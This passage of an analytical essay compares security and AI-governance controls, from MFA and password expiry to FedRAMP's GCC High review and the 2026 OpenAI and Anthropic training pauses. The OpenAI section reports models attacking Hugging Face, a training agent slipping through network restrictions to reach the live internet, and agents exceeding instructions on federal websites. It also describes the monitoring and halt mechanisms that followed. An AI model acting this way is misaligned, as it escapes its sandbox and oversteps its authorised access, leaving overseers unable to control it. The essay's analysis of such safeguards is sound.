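The annual course did no better, since staff who had just taken it were about as likely to click as staff who had taken it many months earlier. Everyone had to take the course, so this comparison can't show how people with no training would behave. The experiment also measured only clicks, so it would miss any benefit from trained staff reporting suspicious emails sooner. Even so, this is much better evidence than most companies have for anything on their checklists, and it suggests that phishing training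 as companies usually run it does very little.

### Forced password changes

Many employers make staff choose a new password every few months. NIST's older guidelines recommended regular changes, according to ISACA's *NIST's New Password Rule Book*. The idea has some logic, because under a 90-day rule a thief who steals a password at a random moment can use it for 45 days on average, rather than indefinitely.

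Forcing people to change their passwords regularly does little to stop a thief who acts within hours, and it leads people to choose worse passwords. NIST explains that people pick weaker ones when they know they will soon have to replace them, and then often make a predictable change, such as adding one to a number. A thief who has stolen "Summer1" can then try "Summer2". NIST stopped recommending regular changes in 2017. Paul Grassi, one of the new guidelines' main authors, said that expiry dates and rules about which characters to use "did little for security" (Strom, 2017). In July 2025, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) went further and banned organisations that follow them from requiring periodic changes. These organisations must still force a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen a password.

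Other checklists changed more slowly. Version 3.2.1 of PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle card payments, required new passwords every 90 days, and version 4.0 kept the rule for systems where users need only a password to log in, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The PCI Security Standards Council now lets companies continuously assess the risk of each account on those systems instead. This is a reasonable compromise, but a similar rule for the customers of service providers took effect on 31 March 2025, less than four months before NIST banned the practice.

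In *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, a public comment to NIST, Hickford (2024) wrote that many security professionals still thought NIST recommended expiry dates for passwords. Auditors probably help sustain the practice, because they can confirm a 90-day setting in seconds. A company that drops the setting to follow the newer science may have to explain itself to an auditor who uses an older checklist, and it can avoid this by keeping the setting.

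### Flaws that survive perfect compliance

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) read security standards line by line and found many flaws, including password expiry. They audited the IRS rules for agencies that hold tax records (Publication 1075), the payment card standard (PCI DSS), and part of the standard for the North American electric grid. They assumed an organisation did exactly what each document required and no more, then asked what could still go wrong.

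They found 148 problems, 81 of them in the IRS rules. They judged that the IRS password rules had pushed agencies into a worse decision than the agencies might have made with no rule. The IRS rules also let technicians restore a backup without checking whether an attacker had tampered with it. PCI DSS covers only the part of a company's network that holds card data, so a company can pass with no security on machines outside that part.

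One of the problems is that the IRS rules require an inventory of devices, but nobody has to compare the devices on the network with those that should be there. An intruder's machine could therefore be listed as legitimate. A register of AI agents like the one described earlier could have the same flaw if a company builds it by scanning for whatever is running.

Four outside experts checked 49 of the problems. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, thought 10 plausible and rejected three. The researchers chose the 49 partly at random from every level of risk but prioritized the more serious ones, so the other 99 may be less serious on average. The researchers rated 34 of the 81 IRS problems as low risk. All four experts had seen auditors use the standards as literal checklists, so the assumption of word-for-word compliance is plausible.

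The study shows that a fully compliant organisation can still be insecure. It didn't compare organisations that comply with similar ones that don't, so it doesn't establish that compliance is useless. New York City's cyber security office, where two of the experts worked, had fixed several of the problems by going beyond the IRS rules, for example by adding an alert whenever a new device joins the network. But its compliance team and several technicians had spent about four months preparing for its last IRS audit, time they could have spent on more such measures.

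Errors in a standard can also last because nobody is responsible for receiving reports of them. Stevens and colleagues found no clear way to report a flaw. The PCI council updated its rules in response to their findings, but the IRS didn't answer their calls, texts or emails, according to Stevens.

### A cheap control that works

Multi-factor login requires something besides a password, usually a code from the user's phone or a tap on its screen. An assessor can check for it as easily as for a password rule, and it has few drawbacks beyond some annoyance and the occasional locked-out employee.

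In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) estimated how much multifactor authentication helps protect business accounts at Microsoft, where they all worked. Users often don't report stolen accounts, so the researchers used a method from epidemiology for counting things people under-report. Specialists reviewed accounts with suspicious activity over five months in 2022 and confirmed 15,195 takeovers of accounts without multifactor authentication. Using a random sample of all accounts, the researchers estimated that these were about 0.2% of the true total, which would be roughly 7.1 million.

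The risk was about 1% for accounts without multi-factor login. The same method gave a risk of 0.0079% for accounts with it, which is 99.2% lower.

Microsoft sells login services, so it has a stake in this result, and the data didn't come from an experiment. Its business customers decide whether to require multi-factor login, and those that do may be more careful in other ways. But accounts without multi-factor login were about 127 times as likely to be compromised, which is too large a difference for that extra care to explain most of it. Even if those accounts were ten times as vulnerable for unrelated reasons, multi-factor login would still cut the risk by about 92%.

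The researchers also found 7,861 accounts where an attacker had the right password and tried to use it, and multi-factor login stopped 98.6% of these attacks. This figure doesn't depend on comparing careful customers with careless ones. Even codes sent by text message, the less effective method, failed in only 1.66% of cases, compared with about 1% for Microsoft's own phone app. The data are from 2022, and attackers have had time since to get better at tricking people out of their codes.

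### What insurers ask for

Insurers pay when a control fails, so they have more reason than most to ask for controls that work. But they rely largely on a company's industry, size, revenue and answers to a security questionnaire, according to *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025). The paper cites earlier researchers who doubted that anyone could find a numerical link between such answers and losses.

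The insurance broker Marsh McLennan has tried. It lists 12 kinds of control that insurers now treat as a minimum, including multi-factor login, tested backups, prompt software updates and phishing training. For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), its analysts matched companies' questionnaire answers with a year of insurance claims from 2020 and 2021. For each question they calculated

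signal strength = *P*(claim | "no") / *P*(claim | "yes").

A score of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to report an incident to their insurer.

| Control | Signal strength | Companies that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that keeps resetting machines to secure settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Fix high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% |
| Fake phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
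| Fix critical flaws within a week | 1.57 | 53% |
| Multi-factor login for remote access | 1.25 | Not given |
| Multi-factor login for administrators | 0.85 | Not given |
| Multi-factor login for remote access, administrators and sensitive data | 1.44 | Not given |

These results seem to contradict the studies of single controls, because phishing exercises score higher than multi-factor login. The most likely reason is that a company's answers about a control also reflect how well the company is run. For example, fixing high-severity flaws quickly scores higher than fixing critical ones quickly, even though critical flaws are more dangerous and fixing them should prevent more harm. This is probably because only a very well-run company fixes high-severity flaws within a week. Similarly, the top score depends on the 4% of companies that don't keep their machines on secure settings, and a company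 that skips such a common control may well be neglecting many others.

Multi-factor login scores poorly partly because of gaps in coverage. Microsoft's estimates of the risk to each account imply that a company that protects 900 of its 1,000 accounts still has about a 66% chance of having at least one compromised over five months, assuming that attacks on different accounts are independent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 100 unprotected accounts. Protecting all 1,000 lowers the chance to about 8%. A company may answer "yes" in both cases if a questionnaire asks only whether it uses multi-factor login. The claims data are consistent with this, since companies that said yes to all three questions did better than those that said yes to any one of them.

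Newer claims data fit this too. In *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), Marsh McLennan reported that companies were 10% less likely to have a breach for each additional 25% of their computers that had threat-detection software. Companies with phishing-resistant multi-factor login were 9% less likely to have a breach than those with the ordinary kind. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that almost every company now has some multi-factor login, so having it no longer distinguishes companies much.

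Companies that rehearsed their response to a breach were also 13% less likely to have a serious incident. A rehearsal mostly helps after an attacker has got in, so this is another sign that the answers identify careful companies. Marsh McLennan thinks rehearsals also prompt companies to improve their other controls, which may be true too. A company deciding what to buy needs to know which explanation is right, although an insurer can set a price without knowing.

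Whether insurers make their customers safer is less clear. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that good ones do, though it acknowledges that scholars are generally sceptical. Its main evidence is that the best quarter of cyber insurers have loss ratios (the share of premiums they pay out in claims) more than 20% below the market's. Ranking insurers by results will always produce some gap, because a few will have had a lucky year. Specialist insurers that help customers with security report similarly low ratios, which suggests the gap isn't all luck. But an insurer can also lower its losses by turning away careless companies, which prevents breaches only if those companies improve their security to get cover.

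### What separates the controls that work

Multi-factor login works much better than phishing training or password expiry. This seems to be because it depends less on people. A thief who has a stolen password but not the owner's phone usually can't get in, however careless the owner was. Password expiry helps only if people choose a new password that nobody could guess from the old one, and training helps only if they read it and remember it when they're busy. Cost and visibility don't explain the difference, since all three controls are cheap and easy to confirm. Automation doesn't explain it either, since software also enforces password expiry.

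This also explains why some kinds of multi-factor login are better than others. A user can be fooled into typing a code into a fake website, but a physical security key works only with the real one. The Rust compiler and the refund agent's missing payroll credentials fit the same pattern, though three controls are too few to establish a general rule.

A checklist can reward companies for how fully they apply a control, with little extra effort. A buyer or insurer could ask what share of a company's accounts can still log in with only a password, instead of whether the company uses multi-factor login, and request that the figure come straight from the login system.

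Checklists make it harder to drop a control that doesn't work. Suppose the annual security course takes half an hour and an employee's time costs $50 an hour. The course then costs $25 per person each year, about the price of a basic security key that lasts several years. A company free to choose should probably buy the keys. But if its insurer requires training, it has to pay for the course first and find the money for the keys elsewhere.

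## When a control would delay a rollout, which gives way?

Multi-factor login takes a user a few minutes to set up, so a company seldom has to choose between it and a launch date, but a slow review or a long test forces that choice. Safety work gave way to sales or convenience in three of the six cases below, and the release gave way to safety work in the other three. These cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often each outcome happens, but they give some idea of why.

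### A review of a product already in use

Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a set of Microsoft office services, including email and Teams, for sensitive US government data. In 2026 ProPublica published an investigation of how FedRAMP came to approve it, based on internal records and interviews with seven current and former officials and contractors. FedRAMP's reviewers approved the product even though they still thought they couldn't judge how secure it was.

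To move agencies to the cloud quickly, the government's 2011 "Cloud First" policy required them to use cloud tools whenever a secure, reliable and cost-effective one existed. FedRAMP was responsible for checking security, but its small staff soon fell behind. Many agencies then reviewed products themselves against FedRAMP's standards, and they could use a product while FedRAMP was still reviewing it. The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High this way in early 2020 and deployed it across the department. FedRAMP's public list then showed the product as "in process", which gave Microsoft free publicity.

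FedRAMP's own review began that April. The reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data travels between servers and where Microsoft encrypts it. Microsoft said that drawing these for every service was too challenging, so the reviewers asked for diagrams of the email service alone. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where along the route the data is encrypted. Former reviewers say that Amazon and Google routinely supply this kind of detail and that Microsoft never did.

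John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact for the review, told ProPublica that FedRAMP had no standard for the drawings, so something was always missing. Microsoft says it found other ways to share the information. The request may have been vague, as Bergin suggests, but people familiar with the company's technology also said its own engineers had struggled to map its products, which are built on decades-old code.

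Microsoft had hired two assessment firms in turn, Coalfire and Kratos. According to a former reviewer, both told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that it was difficult or impossible to get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to speak privately because it knew they might not criticise a paying client openly, much as the factories' own auditors in Gujarat didn't. Coalfire declined to answer ProPublica's questions. Kratos stands by its official recommendation of GCC High, denies that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and says Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams. Microsoft says it knows of no back channel. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, says assessors should report such problems in a formal finding.

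In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted approval. His staff had spent 480 hours on the review over three and a half years. One person could do that much work in 12 weeks, so most of the time was spent waiting.

Microsoft and the Justice Department both objected. At a meeting that December, Melinda Rogers, who had approved the product for Justice, sat beside Bergin and criticised FedRAMP's work. Microsoft, which has since hired Rogers, says she stands by her department's evaluation. A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a new team. The reviewers got through only two services, email and Teams, and found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. They reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

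FedRAMP approved GCC High on 26 December 2024, four years and eight months after the review began. The team explained in its summary that a refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". FedRAMP attached conditions and warned agencies of unknown risks in a cover report. Microsoft told ProPublica that it never received the team's criticism, has met the conditions and stands by its products. The GSA said it had reformed FedRAMP since 2020 but didn't answer questions about GCC High.

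By that point, approval may have been the right decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product's weaknesses cost each agency that uses it $3 million in expected harm, and that a safer product costs $1 million more. An official who decides before any agency installs the product should refuse it. But if moving an agency off the product costs another $5 million, an official who decides after installation would have to spend $6 million per agency to avoid $3 million of harm, and should let those agencies keep it. So if agencies can deploy a product during its review, rejecting it becomes harder to justify as more of them install it, even when the evidence about its security hasn't changed.

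Early deployment also means a vendor loses less by answering slowly. Microsoft wanted the approval, and a Justice official recalls Bergin complaining that the delay stopped the company getting the product "into the market full sail". But Microsoft was already selling it to federal agencies and defence contractors such as Boeing. A vendor that couldn't sell anything until it had drawn the diagrams would probably have drawn them sooner.

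The cost of moving is a reason to let existing users stay on GCC High, but it doesn't justify approving the product for agencies that haven't installed it, since they have nothing to move. If its rules allowed this, FedRAMP could have approved GCC High for existing users only, or set an end date for provisional use at the start.

ProPublica doesn't report any theft of data from GCC High, and the Justice Department thought the cloud was an improvement on the government's old data centres. So it isn't clear that early deployment made anyone's data less safe, and the reviewers complained that they couldn't tell. One of the unknowns emerged in 2025, when Justice officials learned from ProPublica that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the system, although the department barred non-citizens from such work. Microsoft says it had told Justice officials before 2020, though not in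 its written security plan, and has ended the practice.

### FedRAMP's capacity to say no

FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Its director has said the staff are "entirely focused on" approvals at a record pace. In 2025 the GSA announced that FedRAMP had approved 114 services in about ten months, more than double the previous year's total. The GSA also said a typical approval took about five weeks instead of more than a year.

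Twenty-four people who each spent 1,800 hours a year only on reviews could give 90 products 480 hours each. After 480 hours on GCC High, reviewers hadn't got past email. But most services are much simpler, and the newer 20x route may save reviewers some time. Quick approvals needn't be careless, and DORA found no evidence that heavier approval processes made software changes safer.

The more worrying change is in how officials see FedRAMP's purpose. The GSA told ProPublica that its role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure that agencies have enough information to decide for themselves. But under the 2024 White House memo, agencies must normally presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate. Each can therefore leave the decision to the other, and many agencies lack the staff to do a thorough review anyway. GCC High arguably failed even the narrower test,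 since the reviewers' main complaint in 2024 was that they didn't have enough information.

### Premium logs and optional logins

Controls can also give way when they would hardly delay anything. In June 2023, staff at the US State Department noticed someone reading its email. Hackers linked to China had stolen a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge logins and open the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, examined the intrusion in a 2024 report.

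The State Department caught the hackers because it paid for one of Microsoft's more expensive licences. The licence included a log that recorded when someone opened an email, and staff had written their own alert for unusual entries. Customers with cheaper licences didn't get this log, so they couldn't have spotted the intrusion the same way and later had trouble working out what the hackers had read.

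The log couldn't have prevented the theft of the key, and the hackers had already been reading some mailboxes for about six weeks, but without it they would probably have continued for longer. Microsoft could charge for this control, which gave it a reason to keep it out of the standard product. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide basic security logs at no extra charge. Microsoft had already agreed in July 2023, under pressure from the US government's cyber security agency, to include more of the detailed logs in standard licences and to keep standard logs for 180 days instead of 90.

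Snowflake stores and analyses other companies' data. In the spring of 2024, thieves logged in to its customers' accounts with passwords that malware had stolen from users' computers, in some cases years earlier. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, said it and Snowflake had told roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected. The victims included Ticketmaster, the bank Santander and AT&T. The thieves stole call and text records for nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers.

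The accounts the thieves entered didn't have multi-factor login switched on. Snowflake offered it but left users to enrol themselves. Mandiant found no sign of a break-in to Snowflake's own systems, so the company could fairly say its customers had been careless with their passwords. But Snowflake could have protected them all by changing one default, and Microsoft's data suggest that multi-factor login stops the great majority of attacks with stolen passwords.

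After the thefts, Snowflake gave administrators a setting that requires multi-factor login for everyone in an account. In October 2024 it made multi-factor login the default for people in new accounts, and that December it announced a plan to block password-only logins by November 2025. The schedule was gradual because some customers needed time to rewrite programs that logged in automatically with a password.

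Both controls were useful and quick to switch on, so they fit the weak claim better than most. They still gave way, because the vendor would have lost revenue or annoyed users, while most of the harm fell on customers and the people in their records. That mismatch would remain even if controls caused no delay.

### Microsoft stops work on Windows

Microsoft made the opposite choice in January 2002, when Bill Gates, then its chairman, told all staff to put fixing security ahead of adding features when they had to choose between them. The year before, two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, had spread through hundreds of thousands of machines running Microsoft's web server software. The research firm Gartner advised companies that had caught both worms to start looking for replacement software immediately.

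The following month the company stopped developing new features for Windows. About 8,500 engineers took security training and then searched the existing code for flaws. Microsoft had planned for roughly a month, but the work took about two and reportedly cost $100 million. The next version, Windows Server 2003, shipped in April 2003, later than first intended, partly because of the security work.

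Steve Lipner and Michael Howard, who helped run the effort, later reported that Microsoft issued 24 serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003, compared with 62 for Windows 2000 over a similar period. Some of the improvement came from switching off risky features by default, which Microsoft could have done without a halt. The search also missed some serious flaws. In July 2003 Microsoft patched one that Windows Server 2003 shared with older versions, and the Blaster worm soon used it to attack the older ones. Even so, the halt seems to have been worth the money, since worms were driving customers away.

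In its 2024 report, however, the Cyber Safety Review Board cited Gates's memo and concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from putting security first. A month later the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave staff much the same instruction that Gates had given 22 years earlier.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training more than once in 2026, each time after its own models had accessed systems they weren't supposed to. In July, models it was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

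In August, OpenAI also disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Liu (2026) adds in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI thought an upcoming model might cross its "critical" threshold for cyber attacks.

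OpenAI also built new monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watched. According to Fortune (2026), the monitoring should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If they can't rule out a real problem in another 30 minutes, they must pause the run. This gate has a sensible default because work stops while people are still unsure, unlike in the GCC High review, where it continued.

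On 20 September, despite the new safeguards, an agent in training got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and used a public chatbot. It should have seen only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as explaining that its safety case, the written argument for why the run was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run, then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of those models with tools.

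Embarrassment may also have played a part. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the wider halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed another set of incidents on 25 September. Over the summer, its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case, they found already public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

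OpenAI resumed work on 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November. Its frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company has also added reviews that a model must pass before moving from research to staff use, and again before release.

The wider halt lasted about six days, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the cost. The company was already under commercial pressure. Liu reports that its revenue grew 18% between the first and second quarters, which disappointed some investors, while its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion, or about $135 million a day. Altman said in August that the earlier pause would affect later releases but not the ones due soon.

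Some of the Chinese readers Liu quotes suspected that safety could become an excuse for a training run that was going badly. An outsider can't easily tell a pause for safety from a pause caused by a failing run. The suspicion seems weak for the September pause, because OpenAI published an account of a failure that made it look careless, which a company trying to protect its reputation probably wouldn't do.

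### Anthropic's six weeks

In August, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But by September its chief executive was arguing for a general slowdown, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom.

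On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its makers intend. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it needed to.

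Anthropic has also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Customers can still use all of its current models. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it.

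The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates a much smaller effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of six weeks. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is presumably small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, so the new run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

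Anthropic said it was waiting so that better security and alignment would be in place before the run starts, and the delay could still serve that purpose even if it sets capabilities back by only two or three days. But if Lifland's estimate is right, Anthropic gave up less of its lead than Amodei's comparison suggests, although a later product launch could still cost the company sales.

Anthropic's other new rule, which may matter more, is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve future models. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule as AI took over more of the research would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In the same forecasting model, that would delay the first milestone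 by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The AI Futures Project would like an even longer wait.

The company's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, according to Reuters figures cited in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's price is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that shareholders expected the delay to be expensive.

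Critics doubt how much Anthropic will give up. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a September reply to Amodei's first essay, said Amodei was very concerned but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Anthropic went public in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. They could answer the commenter's question if they are free to publish what they find.

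### Who could stop, and what they stood to lose

| Case | Who could have stopped it | What stopping put at risk | What gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC High | FedRAMP | Disruption at agencies already using it | The review |
| Microsoft's detailed logs | Microsoft | Sales of expensive licences | The control |
| Snowflake logins | Snowflake, or each customer | Convenience for users | The control |
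| Windows, 2002 | Microsoft | About two months and $100 million | The release |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI | About six days of frontier work, and longer for one run | The training |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Anthropic | At least six weeks before its next run | The training |

Who would have suffered if nobody stopped explains the difference better than who had the power to stop. Microsoft could have included the logs in every licence, just as it could halt work on Windows. But Microsoft was losing customers because of worms in 2002, OpenAI's agents were ending up on government websites while lawmakers watched, and a thief who copied Anthropic's weights would have its most valuable asset. By contrast, most of the harm from a missing log or a stolen password fell on other people.

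Whether a control gives way also seems to depend on its timing. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work on products that nobody had bought yet, so existing customers lost nothing. FedRAMP's review lasted far longer than the three halts combined, but agencies could keep using GCC High during it. So a company's early tests should be easier to enforce than its late ones, whether or not testing early also reduces rework.

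The companies that halted work also chose when to stop and restart. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". The labs have a reason to want this too. OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

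In its September post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Amodei wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. Both proposals would make safety a condition of going ahead, and both come from companies that sell AI. The White House currently shows little interest in using such a power. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States won't be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported. If Congress does create such a power, it will have to decide what a company may do with a model while officials are still reviewing it. When FedRAMP reviewed GCC High, agencies could use it throughout the review, and by the end the reviewers felt they couldn't refuse it.

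## Does the framing matter, or would the incentives choose the same controls?

What each organisation stood to lose explains most of those six outcomes, regardless of how governance was framed. Microsoft had a commercial reason to keep detailed logs out of its cheaper licences, whatever its managers believed about governance and speed. So perhaps the enabler framing has no effect of its own. Even if every consultancy called governance a brake on innovation, buyers who can't judge safety would still buy the controls they can see, and sellers racing each other would still drop slow tests. On this view, sellers talk about speed because buyers already want it.

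There is a strong case that incentives would lead to the same controls without the framing. The selection argument rests on what buyers reward and what sellers drop, and neither depends on how anyone describes governance. In Burnat and Davidson's model, the vendor provides only the minimum evidence its buyers require, even though the model doesn't include the idea that governance helps innovation.

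The framing matters by itself only if two companies with the same customers, rivals and legal risks would build different controls because they think of governance differently. Suppose each is about to release the refund agent, and the three-week test would cost $200,000, including the cost of delay, and prevent an expected loss of $350,000. The first company puts governance under its head of product and judges it by days to launch, while the second puts it under its head of risk and judges it by losses avoided, minus costs. Running the test would worsen the first manager's results by 21 days and improve the second's by $150,000. After a few such decisions, staff at the first company may stop proposing slow tests.

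If the test would prevent a $20 million loss, the first company's chief executive would probably overrule the head of product. If it would prevent only a $50,000 loss, neither company should run it. So the framing should matter most for controls whose benefits are fairly close to their costs. The two explanations also overlap, since the framing may have led a company to adopt incentives such as a bonus for fast launches.

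### Digital's security kernel

One way to test the rival explanation is to look at a market from before anyone sold AI governance as an accelerator. In the 1980s Digital Equipment, then one of the largest computer makers, spent years on a security kernel for its VAX computers, a layer of software that let several operating systems share one machine while keeping secret data in one from leaking into another. Digital designed the kernel for class A1, the top rating in the Orange Book, the US government's 1983 criteria for secure computers, which required checking the design with formal mathematical methods. According to a 1991 retrospective by Paul Karger, Mary Ellen Zurko and colleagues, the kernel ran well enough that the engineers did much of their own development on it.

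Digital cancelled the project in 1990. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner (2015), who had led the work at Digital, blames an insufficient market. In other retrospectives, the kernel's builders also cite missing features and export rules, which made the kernel harder to sell abroad. Missing features are a predictable result of this kind of assurance, because engineers have to check the design again whenever they add something.

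Nobody needed to call security an enabler for this to happen, so the case supports the rival explanation, but only part of it. An A1 rating from the government would have made the kernel's quality about as visible as possible, yet demand was weak. Many customers didn't want what the higher ratings offered. From class B1 upwards, the Orange Book required mandatory controls, which stop a user from copying secret data into a file that less trusted people can read, even if the user wants to. Lipner writes that by 1990 it was clear that commercial customers wouldn't use such controls. Digital's customers may have been right to want something else, since the Naval Research Laboratory had found that an email system built on this model was almost unusable.

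The official message at the time also favoured strong security. The National Computer Security Center (NCSC), which ran the ratings, believed that vendors would rush to build systems with mandatory controls and that customers would buy them. Its staff called B1 "training wheels" for the higher classes. But the totals from Lipner's yearly counts show that vendors mostly stopped at the lower classes.

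| Class, from weakest to strongest | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|
| C1, discretionary protection | 1 |
| C2, controlled access | 32 |
| B1, labelled protection | 28 |
| B2, structured protection | 6 |
| B3, security domains | 5 |
| A1, verified design | 4 |

These figures include repeat evaluations of new versions, so they overstate the number of products. They peak at C2 because a government committee issued a policy in 1987 requiring agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The NCSC promoted the policy with the slogan "C2 by '92". Evaluations rose from about three a year up to 1990 to seven a year afterwards. Vendors responded to the purchasing rule after years of encouragement had failed, but they went only as far as it required.

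Vendors also behaved much as the selection argument predicts. When evaluators asked for design documents, vendors added staff or hired contractors to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did little to guide developers. IBM's engineers thought that keeping old deleted data out of new files would slow the system too much. IBM's product, RACF, received a C1 rating in 1984, apparently because it lacked this control, while a competitor that included it received a C2.

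The strong products that did reach the market weren't enough either. Meushaw and Simard's *NetTop Eight Years Later* describes a 1999 warning from the National Security Agency's senior advisory board that protection of the government's most sensitive systems had declined dramatically over the previous decade. The decline came even though the NCSC's efforts had produced many high-assurance products.

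The VAX kernel is good evidence that weak demand alone can end an expensive control, and that a powerful agency can't save one by praising it. It is weaker evidence that framing never matters, because the decision to cancel the kernel doesn't seem to have been close. Lipner's later career also fits the view that incentives determine which controls get built. Twelve years after the cancellation, he helped run Microsoft's halt on Windows development, and by then customers were threatening to leave over security.

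### Persuasion before a launch

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Colleagues were usually friendly towards the ethics staff, but few of the staff could require a change before a launch, so they relied on persuasion. One would find out who on a product team had the most influence, to make sure the right people were in the room when he presented his results. Product managers, who controlled the time and money, resisted recommendations that were likely to delay a launch.

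Some of the ethics staff used a version of the enabler framing themselves. One very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and preferred to tell product teams, "I'm here to help you make a better product." She had worked out what her colleagues would listen to, so in this case the incentives seem to have produced the framing, which fits the rival explanation.

But the framing can limit what people ask for. Several interviewees described an ethical problem whose solution was to leave AI out of the feature, which is hard to sell as a better version of the AI product. The framing can also affect who has to prove what. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that the company would lose more money if it didn't slow its product down than if it did. He never saw evidence that strong, so the company carried on. If the company had required proof that the product was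 safe to leave alone, the same uncertain evidence could have led it to slow the product down.

These accounts come from one side of the argument. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, often because of non-disclosure agreements. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk, but those with the worst stories may be unable to, so the direction of the bias isn't clear. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at big technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. If that is typical, many launches go ahead without anyone having to be persuaded.

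Varanasi and Goyal (2023), in *It is currently hodgepodge*, found a similar narrowing in interviews with 23 practitioners from ten organisations. When senior managers ran the responsible AI programme, teams worked mainly on the values that mattered most to the business, such as users' trust, and gave lower priority to values without a business case. An engineer said values were discussed "above my pay grade", and that by the time a project reached him he had a fixed set to implement.

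Such programmes also had the advantage that leaders had already agreed to the chosen values, so the work could affect the whole organisation. Staff who promoted other values on their own often did so on top of their normal jobs and got little credit. A business case may therefore lead a company to work on fewer things but make it more likely to finish them. Whether that reduces harm overall depends on which things the company drops.

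### People who build agents

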